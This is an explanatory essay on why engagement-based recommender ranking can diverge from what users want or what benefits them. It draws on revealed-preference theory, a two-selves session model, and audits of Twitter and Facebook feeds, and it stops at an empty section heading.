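# The revealed-preference fallacy in recommender systems

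## What is the revealed-preference assumption, and why is it called a mistake?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on a social network, videos, songs, news stories or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it works without a query. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace its modern forms to the 1990s and say it is useful because people cannot search for news they have not yet heard of, and because the amount of available material keeps growing.

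Most recommender systems estimate what a person values from their *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and time spent. The revealed-preference assumption is that this behaviour shows what people want. A stronger form adds that people are better off when they get more of what they engage with. Critics call the inference a fallacy because engaging with something doesn't necessarily mean wanting it. For example, a person can watch a video to the end and then wish it had never appeared.

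### How engagement-based ranking works

Platforms have broad aims, such as revenue and user retention, but these don't determine which post a program should show a particular person first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that engagement can guide this choice because every post displayed gets a response, even if the user just scrolls past.

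The ranking runs in four steps. The system gathers candidates, cutting the whole stock of posts down to a few hundred or a few thousand. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, largely from what people with similar records did with similar posts. Next the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Last, it sorts the candidates by score and shows the top ones. In symbols:

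score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action a on item i, and wₐ is the weight the platform assigned to that action.

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a reply at 10, a share at 20 and a press of the "not interested" button at −40, and has three candidate items for one reader.

| Candidate | Like (×1) | Reply (×10) | Share (×20) | "Not interested" (×−40) | Score |
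|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's jibe about local politics | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| A friend's holiday photographs | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.42 |
| An explainer on pension rules | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.32 |

The jibe ranks first because there is an 8 per cent chance that this reader will reply to it, perhaps angrily. The reader is less likely to like it than either of the other posts and five times as likely to dismiss it. If the platform lowers the weight on replies from 10 to 3, the photographs rank first with a score of 0.28, followed by the explainer with 0.25 and the jibe with 0.08. The platform's choice of weight changes the ranking even though the reader's predicted behaviour stays the same.

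Real formulas have the same form. Twitter, now X, was the first major social media platform to publish one, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X's May 2026 description of its For You feed (X, 2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, and combines them in a weighted sum. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, for the Russian site SecurityLab, that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walk-through of the code, lists weights including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, and a rare action such as a report needs a large weight to affect the score, so they don't show that X values one reply as much as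 ten likes.

Nearly every term in these sums is a prediction of something the user will do in passing. The field calls such behavior *implicit* feedback, which a system records while people click, hover and scroll, as distinct from *explicit* feedback, which people give on purpose, such as a rating (Schnabel, 2020). The "not interested" button is a rare explicit signal in a formula that otherwise relies on implicit ones.

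### From consumer demand to feeds

The idea that people's preferences can be learned by observing their choices comes from economics. Older theories of consumer demand explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that goods gave the buyer, which nobody could measure reliably. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys bundle *a* when bundle *b* was also affordable, then *a* is "revealed preferred" to *b*. The theory also requires consistency, through the weak axiom of revealed preference: a shopper who has once chosen *a* over *b* never chooses *b* while *a* is affordable. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases passes a related test, which rules out certain cycles of preference, the purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function.

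The words "as if" matter because a utility function built this way is a compact description of what someone buys. It is useful for forecasting how demand will respond to price changes, which an economist can do without knowing whether the shopper enjoyed the goods.

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. The usual contrast is with a *stated preference*, which a person reports when asked. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the example of a man who says he loves classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Economists have tended to trust what people do over what they say. According to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Raghavan, 2022), platforms also rely on users' behavior to learn what users want.

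That practice relies on two separate inferences. The first infers preference from behaviour (she watched it, so she wanted it). The second infers *welfare*, or how well a person's life goes for them, from preference (she wanted it, so it was good for her). The philosopher Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that welfare economists have often made both at once. On the view he criticises, people choose only what they prefer, and satisfying a preference makes them better off, so every choice is a measurement of welfare.

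Fanciullo objects to the first inference because the word "prefer" has two senses. Suppose Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo says she has a *behavioural* preference for the water, since she is disposed to choose it with everything taken into account, but a *genuine* preference for the wine, since that is what attracts her. Choice is a good guide to behavioural preferences but a poor guide to genuine ones. On a feed, someone who likes each of a cousin's posts about a new business out of duty leaves the same record as someone who is fascinated by the business.

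The second inference can fail even when the first succeeds. A parent may sincerely prefer to suffer some harm in a child's place, but getting that wish does not make the parent better off. Stray and colleagues consider a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos, supposing that research shows such videos are bad for people with the condition. The person's behaviour and stated preference agree, but following them may not serve the person's welfare. Stray and colleagues leave open whether a platform should refuse the request, but the case shows that even perfect knowledge of someone's wishes would not settle what to recommend.

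One alternative is to use *reflective preferences* instead of actual wishes. These are the preferences a person would have after thinking the matter over with good information and enough self-control. Economists have a similar idea, "latent" preferences, which a perfectly rational version of the person would act on. Fanciullo objects that nobody can observe this perfectly rational version, and that the actual person might be indifferent to, or even upset by, what it would choose. Reflective preferences don't require perfect rationality, which weakens the second objection, but an observer still has to guess what they are.

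Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani described the problem for recommenders in "What Does It Mean to Give Someone What They Want?", published on Medium on 11 March 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre where Stray worked, announced the article the next day. According to CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), observing a person's choices cannot establish either what they want or what is best for them. In the field of AI alignment, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites the article along with work by economists who want to move beyond revealed preference.

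The assumption shapes how recommenders are evaluated as well as how they are designed. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says the dominant method treats user behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction, using measures such as the click-through rate (the share of displayed items that people click). If a system ranks items by predicted clicks and researchers grade it by actual clicks, the grade cannot reveal a gap between clicks and satisfaction.

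### Three distortions, and a menu

Clicks are a biased measure of what people want, because people click in a fraction of a second, before they have seen the content. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, which counted a viewer who opened a video and left after five seconds as a success. Clickbait thumbnails, some of them sexualised, became ubiquitous, and the company switched to expected watch time. Advertising has a cruder version of the same problem, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay uses to explain advertisements that feature earwax and toenail fungus. Click rates for advertisements are so low that the system registers a good result if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and it doesn't count the people who recoil.

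Haste is only part of the problem, because even a careful viewer cannot inspect a video before opening it. Stafford describes a classic economic model of the used-car market in which buyers face the same difficulty. They want sound cars and would pay more for them, but they cannot tell them from defective ones, so they offer less. The owners of sound cars then withdraw, and the buyers end up with defective cars. An observer who looked only at the sales would wrongly conclude that the buyers prefer bad cars.

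Watch time corrects for hasty clicks, but it can reward compulsive viewing. Suppose someone opens Instagram's Reels, a stream of short videos, for five minutes at bedtime. She tells herself twice to stop but is still swiping at one in the morning. Any formula based on watch time will count her long series of completed videos as a success. Slow Boring's *The case against Meta* argues that if Reels were truly interesting, people would come away satisfied rather than guilty. That is one commentator's impression, and guilt is an uncertain sign because people also feel guilty about harmless pleasures. But it is still a sign, and watch-time data doesn't include it. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe a person who enjoys a film and wishes she didn't, and they treat that wish as a separate preference, a *meta-preference*. Formal models of the problem go further and split such a user into two selves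 with different aims.

Clicks can reflect lowered expectations. Suppose a man moves to a new town and would like to follow its council, clubs and planning disputes. His feed carries almost none of this and a lot of celebrity gossip, so he clicks on the best of the gossip. The system records an interest in celebrities and shows him more. This fits Stafford's general point that choices mix what people want with what their circumstances allow. Stafford borrows an example from the writer Tom Slee, in which a walker has fallen down a well and a companion offers to throw down a rope for a million dollars. The walker pays, which in a thin sense reveals a preference for paying, but he wanted a free rope.

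At this point a survey would still uncover the newcomer's wishes, but after a year he may have stopped caring about the council. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has lowered or reshaped to fit the options that seem available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were sour. Adaptation is harder to detect than bias or compulsion because the man who has adapted may say he is content with his feed, while the hasty clicker and the midnight swiper would complain if asked.

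All three distortions are worse in a recommender because it both sets the options and records the choice. In the theory of demand, prices and income determine what Samuelson's shopper could have bought, and the economist who records the purchases controls neither. In the August 2026 version of X's code, a few thousand candidates enter, 50 survive the scoring and 35 reach the screen, so a click shows at most that the user liked one of those 35 better than the others. It may not show even that, because people pay more attention to posts near the top, and the system has to estimate how much of a response is due to the post and how much to its position.

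The options a recommender offers also affect the person choosing among them. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) applies the idea of *preference construction* from behavioural economics, which holds that people form some of their preferences as they choose. On this view, using a recommender helps shape the tastes it then measures. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) extends the idea from tastes to character and argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who their users are. This influence need not be bad, and someone whose feed leads her to a lasting love of choral music may be grateful for it. Ashton and Franklin observe that tracing a change to the recommender through causal analysis does not establish whether the change is welcome.

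### What behaviour does reveal

Behaviour still has value as evidence, and the case for using it is better than its critics sometimes allow, partly because it is so abundant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos, gives the company records on more than half a million videos. No survey could collect nearly that much data. Explicit feedback takes effort, as Schnabel notes, and most people will not rate every post they see.

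Behaviour is also hard to fake, at least when it takes time. Anyone can claim to like string quartets, but a record of 847 hours of listening takes 847 hours to produce. The man with the Spotify account may be vain about his tastes or may have forgotten how he spends his evenings, but the log still shows what he played. This argument is weaker for likes, which take one tap and which people give out of politeness.

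Behaviour is often informative. Someone who finishes every video about bicycle repair and skips every one about golf gives the platform accurate information about their interests. But behaviour is more informative about groups than about individuals. The same essay reports that a user engages with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts on most platforms, and with slightly more than five in a hundred on TikTok. The systems are better at finding posts that will appeal to many people, and at matching niche material to the kind of user who might enjoy it, than at predicting what a particular person will engage with.

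These points support treating behaviour as one source of evidence about preference, but the assumption claims more than that. Engineers have sometimes conceded this. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, for example, adjusted the engagement score according to how close the user was to the person posting. If engagement fully captured preference, this adjustment would be unnecessary, because clicks alone would show whether people favour their friends. The Institute's essay interprets the adjustment as an attempt to protect long-term satisfaction that the algorithm could not measure.

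A company can also rank by engagement without believing anything about preferences. Session length and return visits measure attention, and the Knight First Amendment Institute argues in a separate essay that platforms tune their feeds to such measures because they sell attention to advertisers. That would explain the practice, but not for every recommender. Subscription services have to keep their customers, and some news publishers run recommenders with no intention of making money from them. A commercial motive also doesn't justify the practice, and designers and researchers still appeal to preferences when they want to explain why a recommender is good for its users.

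*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) criticises this justification. In the usual account, a recommender estimates what users prefer and then finds good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck observe that this is a moral argument as well as a technical description, because it justifies the system by its effects on welfare and measures welfare by the satisfaction of preferences. The argument therefore needs a theory of which preferences count towards welfare and how choices give evidence of them. They find that most recommender researchers have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and instead appeal vaguely to economic ideas that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have since contradicted. As a remedy, they propose a joint research programme across the disciplines, but they only outline it. Until someone completes it, a platform can show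 that its users engage more with one feed than with another, but it has no agreed way to infer that the feed serves them better.

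## How can a feed that people use more leave them worse off?

One explanation is that platforms sell attention to advertisers, so they have reason to take more of it than users would choose to give. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a model without this motive, which they presented in 2022 and published in *Management Science* in 2024. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy. It can still harm them because it sees how long they stay but not what they get out of staying, and so takes long sessions as a sign that they are happy.

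Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest may want more, or he may have been hoping the host would put the bowl somewhere else, and the host can't tell which from how much he ate. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have been fairly confident that the guest wanted more. A platform has much finer control than any host, because it chooses from an enormous stock of items and can measure how each change affects consumption.

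### Two selves in one session

The model divides each user into an impulsive self, *system 1*, and a reflective self, *system 2*. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and the model counts its gains and losses as the user's own. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities govern the session:

- **v**, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
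- **W**, the outside option, meaning the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes
- **q**, the *span*, which is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- **p**, the *moreishness*, which is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self

If an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self.

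So a session has a wanted part and may then have an overrun. During the wanted part, the reflective self wants to go on, so the user continues whether or not an item also appeals to the impulsive self. After each item, there is a 1 − q chance that the user has had enough, so the wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. Each item adds v and takes away W, so the average total gain is (v − W)/(1 − q).

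The overrun continues for as long as each new item hooks the impulsive self. That gives p/(1 − p) extra items on average, which is one item when p is 0.5 and four when p is 0.8. The user gets nothing from them and gives up W each time. Adding the two parts together gives:

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The overrun lengthens the session and lowers utility. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based on what a visit is usually like, and stays away if the utility would be negative.

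### What the platform sees

Suppose the outside option is worth W = 1, each item is worth v = 2 and the span is q = 0.8, and the platform tries increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Each step down to p = 5/6 looks to the platform like an improvement, after which the user quits entirely. Raghavan and his co-authors call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the choice that maximises session length leaves the user with zero utility. While the user is still gaining something, making the content slightly more moreish lengthens the session, so the optimisation continues until the gain is gone. They connect this with the familiar case of someone who announces that they are deleting their account and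 turns out to have been one of the platform's heaviest users.

Now compare a feed with no moreishness and a longer span (p = 0 and q = 0.9). Its sessions also last 10 items on average, but the user gains 10, whereas the user gains nothing from the feed with p = 5/6. The platform therefore cannot tell from average session length which feed benefits the user.

Material that hooks people is often more enjoyable as well, so a platform shouldn't necessarily remove everything moreish. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and q stays at 0.8. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length rises throughout, from 5 to about 14.5. The platform would therefore be right to trust engagement up to about p = 0.55, but it couldn't tell from session lengths that utility falls after that point.

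Changes to the interface can have the same effect as changes to the content. For example, a video site might test how many suggestions to show after each video. More suggestions help the reflective self find something good, but each one could also draw in the impulsive self. If each suggestion independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, showing five will draw the user in 67 per cent of the time. A site that maximises session length will tend to show more suggestions than is best for the user. This does not always hold, because a user who fears being drawn in may become choosier and leave earlier.

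### Two causes of misalignment

According to the paper's first general theorem, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, then it is either more moreish, or it has a longer span and less valuable items. If it isn't more moreish, its extra length must come from the part of the session the user wants, so its span is longer. Since the user still gains less overall, each item must be worth less.

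A feed can combine long span with low value even when its users are not impulsive. With p = 0 and W = 1, moving from v = 3 and q = 0.8 to v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 doubles average session length from 5 to 10 but halves utility from 10 to 5. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The viewer willingly watches the whole series, since each part is still better than stopping with the job half done. A screen-time limit would not help her, because she never watches for longer than she wants to. She needs a better video, but a platform that maximises viewing time has no incentive to find it for her.

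A second theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a good guide, namely that no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness never exceeds α, and every item's value lies within β of some typical value v₀. A platform that maximises session length then costs the user at most

2β × (session length on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of 5 items on the best feed, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a utility of about 5. If moreishness can reach 0.8, the second term alone is 8.2, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A conference poster by Raghavan and his co-authors gives calculus tutorials as a case where behaviour is likely to be a good signal, since the most-viewed one might simply be the best.

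These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If higher quality raises both value and span, and p stays at zero, the longest sessions are also the best ones even though the items differ in value. A platform observes neither moreishness nor value, so it can't check from its session data whether the theorem applies.

### Telling chips from salad

Many platforms survey some of their users about how satisfied they are. The answers are far scarcer than behavioural data, but in this model a small number of them can show whether the behavioural data are trustworthy. The simplest check is whether the changes that lengthened sessions in past experiments also tended to lower satisfaction. If they did, the platform should rely less on session length.

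A finer check is to compare short and long sessions on the same feed. A very long session may come from lasting interest or from the user continuing long after they wanted to stop. When span exceeds moreishness (q > p), lasting interest is the more likely cause, and beyond some length satisfaction rises as sessions get longer. When moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. If the two are equal, about half of each additional item belongs to the part of the session the user wanted, so satisfaction rises with length only if v is more than twice W.

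Applied to the two feeds whose sessions both average 10 items, the formula gives these average utilities:

| Items in the session | Chips (p = 5/6, q = 0.8) | Salad (p = 0, q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 20 | −1.7 | 20 |
| 40 | −9.4 | 40 |

A few hundred honest answers could distinguish these two feeds, but average session length could not. Satisfaction may also rise with session length and then fall. Raghavan and his co-authors would take that as a sign of valuable but very moreish content, and suggest that the platform help users stop sooner. The check is fairly coarse, though. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, satisfaction rises with session length, yet the user would be better off with less moreish content.

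A platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the model, people overrun their intended length by an average of p/(1 − p) items, where p is moreishness, so an average overrun of four items implies a moreishness of 0.8. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise the overrun, since it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

Some evidence supports asking about the gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people, most of them undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them after 1,445 social media sessions. Regret correlated weakly with session length (0.20) and more strongly with having stayed longer than intended (0.48). In a statistical model that included both, the effect of length fell by half and the effect of overrunning barely changed. For sessions of the same length,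 regret was also higher between midnight and 10 a.m., as one would expect if people were giving up something more valuable, in this case sleep. The sample is small, and people rated regret and overrunning in the same short survey, so regretting a session may have made it seem longer than planned. The study also pools many people and apps, so it can't show which kind of feed any one platform runs.

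Usage data can offer clues that a feed is moreish, without a survey. If people often leave right after a break reminder, the content before it was probably keeping them there against their wishes. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Longer sessions from fewer visitors are another clue, because people with better things to do leave first as a feed gets more moreish.

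Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, extend this last idea. They object that users in the original model either come or stay away entirely, whereas real people vary in how often they visit. In their version, each visit makes another more likely. The part of this effect due to moreishness fades quickly, while the part due to utility lasts, and they prove that under certain conditions a platform can separate the two using only the timing of visits and what people saw. They have tested the method only on synthetic data, and it leaves out long-term addiction, in which people might keep returning to something that does them no good.

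### How far the assumptions hold

The model counts only the reflective self's gains, so it gives no weight to any pleasure the chips bring during the overrun. This is a moral assumption as well as a psychological one, and the size of the harm depends on it. If each overrun item were worth half of what the user gives up for it, the chips feed would leave her with a utility of 2.5 instead of zero.

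The assumption that people correctly forecast what a visit will be worth matters even more, because it means that no one in the model ends up worse off on average than they would be without the platform. Anyone who expected a loss would stay away. "Worse off" in the model therefore means worse off than on a different feed. If forecasts can be wrong, a feed can leave people worse off than if the platform didn't exist. For example, with the earlier values of v, W and q, a user who believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4.

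Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured such errors in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants given no intervention underestimated their future use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The study attributes a much larger share of use, 31 per cent, to self-control problems. People seem to know roughly how much they will scroll, and many also foresee trouble stopping, since 78 per cent of those offered a tool for limiting their screen time set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. But it is easier to forecast minutes than to forecast their value, and the model holds only if people get the value right.

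The same experiment points to habit formation, which the model omits. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. If use today increases use next month, a moreish feed harms users beyond the session in which they overrun, and the number of return visits becomes harder to interpret.

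Users are also less free to stay away than the model implies. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that people may remain on a platform they wish didn't exist because leaving by themselves would cut them off from everyone else. In the model's terms, other people's presence lowers W. If a user stays, we can then conclude only that staying is better for her than leaving by herself, not that the platform benefits her. They also stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot from it, as the user does in the table's rows for p = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

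Finally, the model draws every item in a session from the same fixed mix, whereas real feeds respond to what the user has just done. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a related case in which the reflective self decides whether to start an item, the impulsive self determines how long it lasts, and the algorithm learns from each response. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a distracting singer. If she listens for ten tracks when she accepts the singer and four when she is offered calm music, she must turn the singer down more than 60 per cent of the time before an algorithm that maximises listening does better by offering calm music.

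Each time she refuses an item, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up serving the algorithm's goal. Adaptation therefore helps patient users but can leave impatient ones stuck with what tempts them. Users need much less foresight if the platform adds a small signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click that brings no immediate benefit, because they can then express disinterest without refusing the item.

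## How far apart are engagement and what users value?

The two-self model explains how a platform could lengthen sessions while its users got less out of them, but not how often this happens on real platforms. To measure the gap, researchers need to know which posts an engagement-based algorithm picks for a person and whether that person wants those posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of data on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

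### An audit of Twitter

Through an online crowd-working site, the team recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's engagement-based feed, covering the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. They left out advertisements.

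Participants then answered questions about the roughly twenty posts in random order. For each one, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, reported how the post made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also rated its leaning, said whether it expressed hostility to their political opponents, and reported how it affected their view of each side.

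The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts in any feed, so if we only counted the angry posts in an algorithmic feed, we would blame the algorithm for the user's own choice. Even with this comparison, it's possible that a user follows an account mainly for its angriest posts and is glad when the algorithm picks them out. The question about wanting to see similar posts tests for this.

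The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much posts in the chronological feed varied. A positive number means the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

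As a rough guide, suppose the scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both feeds. A difference of 0.47 SD would then mean that a random post from the algorithm was angrier than a random post from the chronological feed 63 times out of 100. The algorithm's post would have the higher preference rating 52 times out of 100 overall, based on the difference of +0.06 SD, and 45 times out of 100 for political posts.

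The algorithm's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. They left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (−0.17 SD) and a slightly better one of their own (0.08 SD). Readers felt happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and her co-authors had expected the engagement-based feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms choose algorithms that bring users back.

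Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. But users' ratings barely favoured that feed, and for political posts they favoured the other one. One would expect this if people often reply to posts they would rather not have seen, such as an insult aimed at their own party.

Users in the audit still rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as a guide to what people want. Since the political posts it picked did worse, the improvement must have come from the other posts or from a different mix of the two. People may also understate their taste for angry politics because it embarrasses them, in which case part of the −0.18 reflects what they are willing to admit. The researchers also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answer the questions about the posts' content,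 and its answers showed the same broad pattern of anger and hostility. But those answers can't show whether readers were candid about what they wanted.

### A feed ranked by stated preference

The researchers also used the answers to simulate a feed that ranks by stated preference. They gave each post a score of 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They kept the ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random. For a user who said yes to seven posts, was indifferent to eight and said no to five, the feed would contain the seven plus three of the eight, chosen at random.

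Posts in the simulated feed were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-based feed. The simulated feed was also less partisan and contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat's feed, for example, would tend to lose Republican posts that insult Democrats but keep Democratic posts that insult Republicans. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two feeds affected readers' views of either side.

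A feed can therefore become both more pleasant for its reader and more one-sided. A small change to the method seems to help. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, the feed contained much less such hostility and no more material from the reader's own side than the other feeds.

These results come from a simulation that had only about twenty posts to choose from for each user, half of them picked by the engagement-based algorithm. People might welcome civil posts from their political opponents, but the pool may have contained few. A platform ranking by stated preference could search thousands of posts.

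The audit also captured each feed at a single moment, so it missed slower effects. If authors have learned to write angrily because anger gets more exposure, the chronological feed has become angrier too, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect. But the changes in how people felt about each side may fade. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey; 53 per cent were aged 18 to 34, against 33 per cent in the survey. They also had to consider every post, whereas people scrolling through a feed ignore many.

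### Hasty clicks and out-groups on Facebook

Facebook gives a different picture of how engagement relates to group loyalty. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, start from the psychological finding that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. They predict that an algorithm trained on hasty behaviour will favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection. Their model can be written as:

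P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = u × (1 − b × g)

Here u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose in haste. If u = 1, the user clicks on a post from her own group 73 per cent of the time. She clicks on a post from another group 67 per cent of the time when b = 0.3 and 60 per cent when b = 0.6. She values the posts equally, but an algorithm that ranks by clicks will put the post from the other group lower.

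The researchers tested the prediction in a laboratory, where participants chose among films that strangers had recommended. They randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested the stranger belonged to the participant's own group or to another one. Participants favoured their own group's recommendations, especially when rushed, and a recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

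They then audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from quick reactions, while People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from choices that users reported making more deliberately. Participants said how much they wanted to see each post. News Feed tended to rank wanted posts higher, but among posts that users wanted equally, it ranked those by friends of another race lower. In the American sample, the least-wanted quarter of own-group posts ranked nearly as high, on average, as the second-least-wanted quarter of out-group posts. In India, the same pattern held between Hindus and Muslims. They detected no such bias in People You May Know in either country.

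The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the Facebook comparison can't show that haste is the cause. Participants might also have hidden their prejudices when they rated the posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that if they had hidden their prejudices, the friend suggestions should have looked biased too. They add that an algorithm can spread bias between users because it pools their records. If some people click less on out-group posts, those posts can rank lower in the feeds of people without that bias.

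For race and religion, ranking by what people say they want would give outsiders' posts more room than ranking by engagement does. For politics, it gave them less room in the Twitter simulation. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as by reflex. Someone who would be dismayed to learn that her feed hides her Black friends' posts may be content for it to hide posts from the other party. Asking people what they want can therefore correct only the biases they would disown.

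### Paying to use it, and paying to be rid of it

Neither audit measured how much people use a platform against their own wishes. The best-known estimate is the 31 per cent of use that *Digital Addiction* attributes to self-control problems. It is based on a 2020 experiment that, according to Allcott and colleagues' policy brief, focused on six major platforms. The researchers fitted an economic model of habit and self-control to the experiment's results, then used it to calculate how much less people would use the platforms without self-control problems. For someone who spends two hours a day on them, the reduction would be about 37 minutes.

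That is a large amount of unwanted use, but by the same estimate more than two-thirds of use has other causes. The estimate also covers all use together, so it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, boredom or a phone within reach. Allcott and colleagues found that people pay little attention to how their current use forms future habits, and changing which posts they see would not by itself correct that.

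Even people with no self-control problem can use a platform they wish didn't exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students what access to TikTok and Instagram was worth to them. TikTok users would pay an average of $55 to have it for four weeks, or $39 when fewer other students on campus used it. But the same users would give up an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. Including the minority of students who didn't use TikTok raised that average to $43.

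The two answers are consistent. If we take a campus without TikTok as the zero point and treat the averages as one typical user's values, they imply the following:

| Situation over four weeks | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including this user | −$24 |
| Everyone has it except this user | −$79 |

When everyone else is on TikTok, joining makes a user $55 better off, so a perfectly rational person joins. But everyone would still prefer the first row. When students were asked why they used something they wished everyone would lose, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out, followed by reasons such as entertainment, information and addiction. Students differed from one another, which the averages don't show, and college campuses may be unusually prone to this trap because students share so much of their social life.

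The finding weakens the inference from people's choices to their welfare, though it concerns the decision to join a platform and has no direct bearing on which posts a recommender should show. TikTok could rank videos exactly as each student wished, and the students might still prefer a campus without it. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company can raise demand by making life worse for nonusers, for instance through features that separate account holders from everyone else. The resulting increase in usage would look like the result of a better product.

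### The industry's reply

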